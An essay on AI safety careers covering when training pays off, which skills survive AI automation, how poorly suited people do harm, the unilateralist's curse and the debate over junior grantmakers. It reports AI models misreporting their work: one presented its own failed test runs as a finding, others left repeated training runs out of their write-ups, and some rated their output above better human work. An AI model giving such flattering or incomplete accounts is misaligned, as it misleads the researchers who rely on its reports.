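Preparation takes time, and some people in AI safety think there is little of it left. Suppose Petra could start work now and do one unit of good a year. Alternatively, she could train for two years, do nothing useful during that time, and then do 1.5 units a year. If T years of useful work remain in total, training is better when:

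1.5 × (T − 2) > T

This is true only if T is more than six. The training costs her two units of work, and she makes them up at half a unit a year, so it has to stay useful for four years after it ends. The general rule is:

payback time after training = length of training ÷ proportional gain in output

By this rule, if a month spent learning to use AI models better raised her output by 20%, she would make up the lost work in five months.

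Petra's useful years could end because AI systems do her job better than she can, a catastrophe happens, or somebody solves the problem. They could also end because she leaves the field, which doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

People who learn while doing useful work give up less. The next table shows how many years of useful work must remain in total for two years of training to break even. The rows show how much useful work people do during the training, compared with what they would have done without it.

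| Useful work during training | If later output rises by 25% | If it rises by 50% | If it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Half as much | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Four-fifths as much | 3.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |

Two years at an ordinary technology company belong in the top row, unless the person also donates or does some safety work on the side. People who follow Karnofsky's advice can easily overlook the contribution they give up in those years, because a good job doesn't feel like training. A doctorate can also mean giving up a lot of useful work. If the research in a five-year doctorate is half as useful as a job would have been, and the degree raises later output by 50%, the doctorate increases total output only if more than ten years remain when it starts.

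Nobody knows how many years remain. If Petra thinks three years and 15 years are equally likely, she can expect 9 units of good without training and 10.5 with it. She should therefore train, even though she would regret it if only three years remained. If her useful work instead has the same chance of ending each year it continues, training is worthwhile when that chance is below about 18%, which means she expects more than about five more years of work. This threshold is lower than six years because she gains a lot if the work lasts much longer than expected.

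But a year's work may be worth more if time is short, because other people will have less time to do what she leaves undone. In the example with three or 15 years, the two choices are equally good if a year's work is worth three times as much in the shorter case.

All these figures hold only if Petra's new skills keep their value for as long as she works. If AI models made those skills worthless three years after she finished training, she would have regained only 1.5 of the two units she gave up, however long her career lasted.

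### Which skills keep their value as AI improves?

AI models already do a good deal of the work of building new ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

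The estimate relies heavily on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how people did them, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

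A test at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, gives a clearer idea of what people still do better than AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about any figure based on a model's rating of its own contribution.

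An earlier round of the test shows how poor judgement can spoil competent work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the tested models' output too tightly, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

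Employers who spoke to MATS expected a similar change in the demand for skills. They thought that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They expected to put more weight on research taste, strategic judgement, working with people and directing AI systems. AI companies still want Iterators, the quick experimenters, but now look for ones with exceptional research taste.

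Reproducing published results is one skill that has already lost much of its value to employers. In 2024, AI models succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark for rerunning a paper's code and confirming its findings. Fifteen months later they had almost solved it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Reproducing a paper is still a good way to learn a method.

The ability to check a model's work has become more useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that matched one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The better attempt achieved about 15% of the paper's improvement once the researchers allowed for its slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance.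 Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. The write-ups alone would have misled readers, so the researchers had to check every result.

Newcomers have usually learned to check work by doing a lot of it themselves, and they may get fewer chances if employers hire fewer juniors. But if AI cuts an experiment from ten working days to two, a newcomer can choose five times as many experiments in a year and see how each turns out. That should help them learn to make small choices, such as what to test next. It helps less with learning which research questions matter, because it may still take years to find out whether anyone uses the answers.

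### Could AI take over judgement and management too?

Research taste may not remain a human advantage for long either. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Researchers spend much of their day making such choices. The experiment didn't test the separate skill of deciding which project to start, but the trend gives little reason to assume that AI models can't learn it.

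Epoch's best average score also rose, from 65% in October to 82% in November. The two rounds may not be perfectly comparable, but even a much smaller gain would be fast for one month. Owen and Bye also call progress exceptionally fast, despite the poor results in their own test.

Employers' forecasts cover too short a period to settle the question. If Petra spends two years acquiring research taste and it raises her output by half, it has to stay valuable until six years from now to make up for the time spent. The employers were looking only two to five years ahead, so she could end up worse off by following their advice even if all their predictions were right.

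People may also do less supervising than the phrase "directing AI systems" suggests. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and only about 50 reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. People still have to design the monitors and decide what counts as dangerous, but that work needs only a few experts.

Future demand for managers is hard to predict. Some field-builders think AI could plausibly take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, which would favour people who run organisations. But if two people with AI agents can replace a team of six researchers, they will have less need for a research manager. Work that depends on personal trust or legal authority may last longer. An AI model could write all of a legislator's briefings, but the legislator would still have to cast the vote and might want advice from someone they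 had known for years. Even this depends on what people will accept from AI, which could change.

Petra can lose less if her forecast is wrong by training in stages. If she divides the two years into four six-month courses, each useful on its own, she risks six months of work at a time instead of two years. Before starting the next course, she can test a current AI model on some of the exercises. If she took a two-year degree that was useful only once finished, she would lose most of her work by stopping early.

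## Where can a poorly suited person do harm?

If Petra spends two years training for the wrong job, she mostly wastes her own time. In some jobs, a poor fit does much more harm to other people. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the example of a novel that nobody will publish, which only wastes some of its author's time. But someone who works in a small, disputed field can leave the whole field worse off than if they had never joined.

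Other researchers usually ignore a weak theoretical paper, so it mainly wastes the author's salary and the supervisor's time. A poorly suited person can do more harm in the six kinds of work below, because people act on the result before anyone finds the mistake, or because nobody can undo the mistake afterwards.

| Work | How a poorly suited person could do damage | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|
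| Advocacy with lawmakers | Exaggerates a danger, so that a lawmaker stops listening to anyone in the field | Accuracy, and patience with opponents |
| Handling confidential or dangerous information | Passes on a detail without realising it is sensitive | Discretion, and a habit of asking first |
| Security | Skips a dull precaution, and a thief copies a model | Consistency |
| Grantmaking | Funds a harmful project that other funders had good reason to refuse | Good judgement of people and plans |
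| Leading an organisation | Grows too fast or ignores criticism, and takes the staff along | Willingness to let others overrule them |
| Testing powerful models | Reports that a dangerous model is safe, or gives it access it shouldn't have | Suspicion of their own results |

The last column is partly guesswork, because nobody seems to have measured which traits prevent harm in these jobs.

Some of the damage comes from ordinary lapses. A security engineer who has a 1% chance of skipping a precaution each day has an 87% chance of skipping it at least once in 200 working days. A brilliant engineer who finds routine boring may therefore be a worse choice than a less gifted one who never skips precautions.

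Newcomers often can't tell which parts of dangerous information are sensitive. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may want to warn the public, but 80,000 Hours points out that the warning could also give the idea to people who would act on it.

A person testing AI models could mistake an error for a discovery, as did the AI model that spoiled Epoch's pilot experiment. If the test were meant to detect a dangerous ability, runs that failed for technical reasons might make the tested model look safe.

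Research can also do harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding low-quality research that discredited a promising approach, or advocacy that caused a political backlash. They didn't name the grants, so outsiders can't judge whether the recipients were unsuited to the work or unlucky.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose anyone who takes a certain job has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so leaving the post empty would be slightly better. Yet someone who asked five people who had held the job how it went would have a 59% chance of hearing about no harm.

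In a job like this, avoiding disasters matters more than getting a lot done. A person who is 50% more productive when things go well, but runs the same risk of disaster, raises the expected value to 3.5, while a person of ordinary productivity who halves that risk raises it to 4.5.

A disaster is also weaker evidence about the person responsible than it seems. Suppose four-fifths of the people in a job are careful and have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while the rest are careless and have a 10% chance. Careful people will then cause two-thirds of the disasters, because there are more of them.

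### How well-meaning people make things worse

80,000 Hours thinks accidental harm is most likely in new fields where success is hard to measure, experts disagree, and opponents can use one person's mistake against everyone. It considers global health fairly safe by these standards and says AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends.

The most obvious way to do harm is to make a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who realised in 1847 that handwashing could save patients' lives. Infections fell sharply on his unit, but he fell out with colleagues, the hospital demoted him, and doctors there gave up handwashing. 80,000 Hours suggests that clearer communication and better relationships might have saved thousands of lives. That is plausible, though a more tactful doctor might also have failed.

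Mistakes can also damage the reputation of people who had nothing to do with them. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away. When FTX collapsed and prosecutors charged him with fraud, the causes he had supported suffered too. The case is weak evidence about fit in the usual sense, because he had been extremely good at raising money, but it shows why a leader needs a board that can block their decisions.

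Ability can make the harm worse. A project that does some good can still do harm overall if it takes money and staff from a better one, and this is more likely when its founder is unusually persuasive.

First impressions are hard to correct. In its early days, 80,000 Hours got easy publicity by promoting well-paid careers in finance as a way to fund charities. It wasn't confident that this was the best option, and it has since said several times that most people shouldn't do it, but many still think it is the organisation's main advice. In a talk on accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer say that the reputation of the first person to speak publicly for an idea, such as AI safety, may become attached to the idea. This helps if the person does it well, but does harm if they displace someone better.

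People can also do harm by discouraging others. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian and so deters a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance. Similarly, someone who announces a new AI safety project and then neglects it may stop a more suitable person from starting one. Finally, every newcomer takes up some of their colleagues' time, because larger groups are harder to coordinate.

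### The unilateralist's curse

A group can do harm even if each member has good intentions and is usually right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered situations in which any one member of a group can go ahead with something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If the project is harmful, and each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it is good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

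1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 65%. The person who acts will be whoever overestimates the project most.

One careless person can undo the caution of everyone else. If nine people each have a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 9%. Adding a tenth person who is just as careful raises it to 10%, but adding one with a 50% chance of error raises it to 54%.

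The reverse problem occurs when any one person can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will lose many good projects. The next table shows what happens when ten people each misjudge a project 10% of the time, in either direction, and the project needs a certain number of supporters to go ahead.

| Supporters needed | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good project |
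|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 26% | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 7% | Almost 0 |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 8 | Almost 0 | 7% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 65% |

Requiring even one more supporter makes a big difference. 80,000 Hours advises against a project if a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant harm. If three in ten counts as a significant minority, this is like requiring eight supporters, and the group loses 7% of its good projects. But the table's figures hold only if people's mistakes are unrelated. If all ten learned about AI safety on the same course, they may share a blind spot, and a vote will then catch fewer mistakes.

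Bostrom and colleagues give some real examples. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it, although the governments that knew had all kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

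Their first remedy is for people to share their information and reasoning. If that is impossible or doesn't settle it, each person can ask whether the project would still look good if everyone else had decided against it. In one of their models, with four people able to act, each should go ahead only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing. People can also agree to follow a majority vote even if they still disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February.

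Funders can make the same mistake. If several consider a harmful project separately, it will get money as long as one of them overrates it. 80,000 Hours therefore considers it part of a grantmaker's job to find out whether others turned a proposal down, and why.

### Should inexperienced people make grants?

People in AI safety disagree about how much experience a grantmaker needs. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that his organisation urgently needed more grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that if a position went unfilled, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and named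 four such people on his team who had moved a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that an anonymous grantmaker, who had started young, gave three reasons for hiring young people. First, senior AI safety staff often do more good where they are. Second, experienced people from outside the field don't always work out, and traits such as initiative and commitment to the funder's aims don't depend on experience. Third, years of political advocacy teach people less than one might expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked.

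Critics doubt that people who have never done political advocacy can judge it well. 80,000 Hours reports that applicants for grantmaking jobs usually need professional experience and a good knowledge of AI safety, because funders are careful about whom they trust with millions of dollars. Hazell got his job at Coefficient Giving soon after graduate school, but he told the blogger Scott Alexander that the field needed grantmakers with perhaps six or more years of work experience. He later clarified that grantmakers don't have to be senior, although senior people are scarcer. He added that many bright applicants lack other important traits.

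Alexander also pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to investigate projects and direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it doesn't and the other fund is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that the fund mostly responds to applications, whereas his new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders, which requires more knowledge of the field. He also wondered whether people with more time and context would have made all of the same grants.

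Neither side has published evidence on how well junior grantmakers choose. The four graduates got grants approved, but that doesn't show the grants did good, and Muehlhauser picked the examples himself. Studies have found that years of experience barely predict performance in ordinary jobs, but they measured typical performance, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters. One commenter called Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Even if that is right, it shows that the grantmakers were unsuited to the job only if they ignored something they could have known at the time.

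How much harm a poorly suited person does depends largely on who checks their work. Suppose a new graduate recommends 20% of harmful projects. An experienced grantmaker working alone funds 10%. If a senior colleague catches three-quarters of the graduate's mistakes, only 5% of harmful projects are funded. If the colleague is too busy to catch more than a quarter, 15% are funded. Muehlhauser accepts that he can hire only so many junior people before he needs more managers. Hazell's impression is that AI safety funders now investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year ago, which makes a good second opinion more valuable.

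Leaving the post empty does harm too, because a project that a funder could support now may no longer be possible next year. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. A grant let them start an organisation, and she thinks it probably wouldn't have happened with fewer staff.

### Can warnings do harm?

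80,000 Hours expects its advice about accidental harm to affect cautious people most, although they need it least. Suppose Rosa and Felix are both considering a job that does 10 units of good if it goes well and 100 units of harm if it goes badly. Rosa has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and Felix has a 20% chance, so their expected contributions are 7.8 and −12. If a warning frightens Rosa away and Felix ignores it, the warning does harm, because it loses Rosa's expected contribution without preventing Felix's.

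*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already conform too much, because employers, courts and friends punish dissent and better ways of doing things are hard to find. The essay lists people who did great good by acting without permission, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Semmelweis. 80,000 Hours uses Semmelweis as a warning about quarrelling with colleagues, but he was also right when most of his profession was wrong.

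Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of conformity. They suggest people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others. They also argue that the unilateralist's curse could be real even if it has done good overall by offsetting too much deference to authority.

Their model assumes that everyone wants the same thing. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. But as a commenter on the essay observes, many of those colleagues had taken part in what the documents revealed. Similarly, if an employee of an AI company discovers a danger, colleagues who own shares in the company may not be neutral judges of whether to report it. That employee should also ask people who have nothing to gain from silence.

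People judge their own abilities poorly, so a person who worries about doing harm can't learn much from the worry. Rosa would do better to ask someone who has watched her handle a sensitive task, and to let the employer compare her with Felix.

### Which safeguards help?

80,000 Hours generally recommends working in an area for at least one to three years before leading a project or taking on higher-stakes work, preferably at an organisation that can supervise newcomers. It makes exceptions for emergencies such as Covid-19. The amount of checking should depend on what could go wrong, so someone who proposes a major change in government policy needs much more than a student who runs a few university events.

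But supervision is scarce, as MATS found, so an applicant for a sensitive job should ask who would check their work and how many other people that person supervises. If nobody has time to check it, a less sensitive job may be a better place to start.

Employers already rely heavily on references, and for sensitive jobs they could ask referees specifically when the candidate last made a serious mistake and how soon they told someone. A trial without serious errors is less informative, because someone with a 10% chance of a serious error in each decision still has a 53% chance of making six decisions without one. A supervisor can learn more from the candidate's small errors and from how they reached each decision.

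Shared decisions help only if people are willing to object. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues become less inclined to criticise someone who grows more successful, and says that the head of a larger project needs a board and strong co-founders to check the most important decisions. It also says that a project's leader has a strong reason to drop it if several advisers think it is dangerous, but only a weak reason if one adviser thinks it is pointless, because most new ideas leave somebody unimpressed.

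Newcomers can also start with decisions that others can reverse. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggests letting more people make very small grants or work part-time, then giving the best of them larger budgets. But a small budget doesn't always mean a small risk, as Austin's rabbits showed. A funder can decline to renew a $5,000 grant to a reading group that goes badly, but nobody can take back a published report that explains how to misuse an AI model, even if it cost the same amount.
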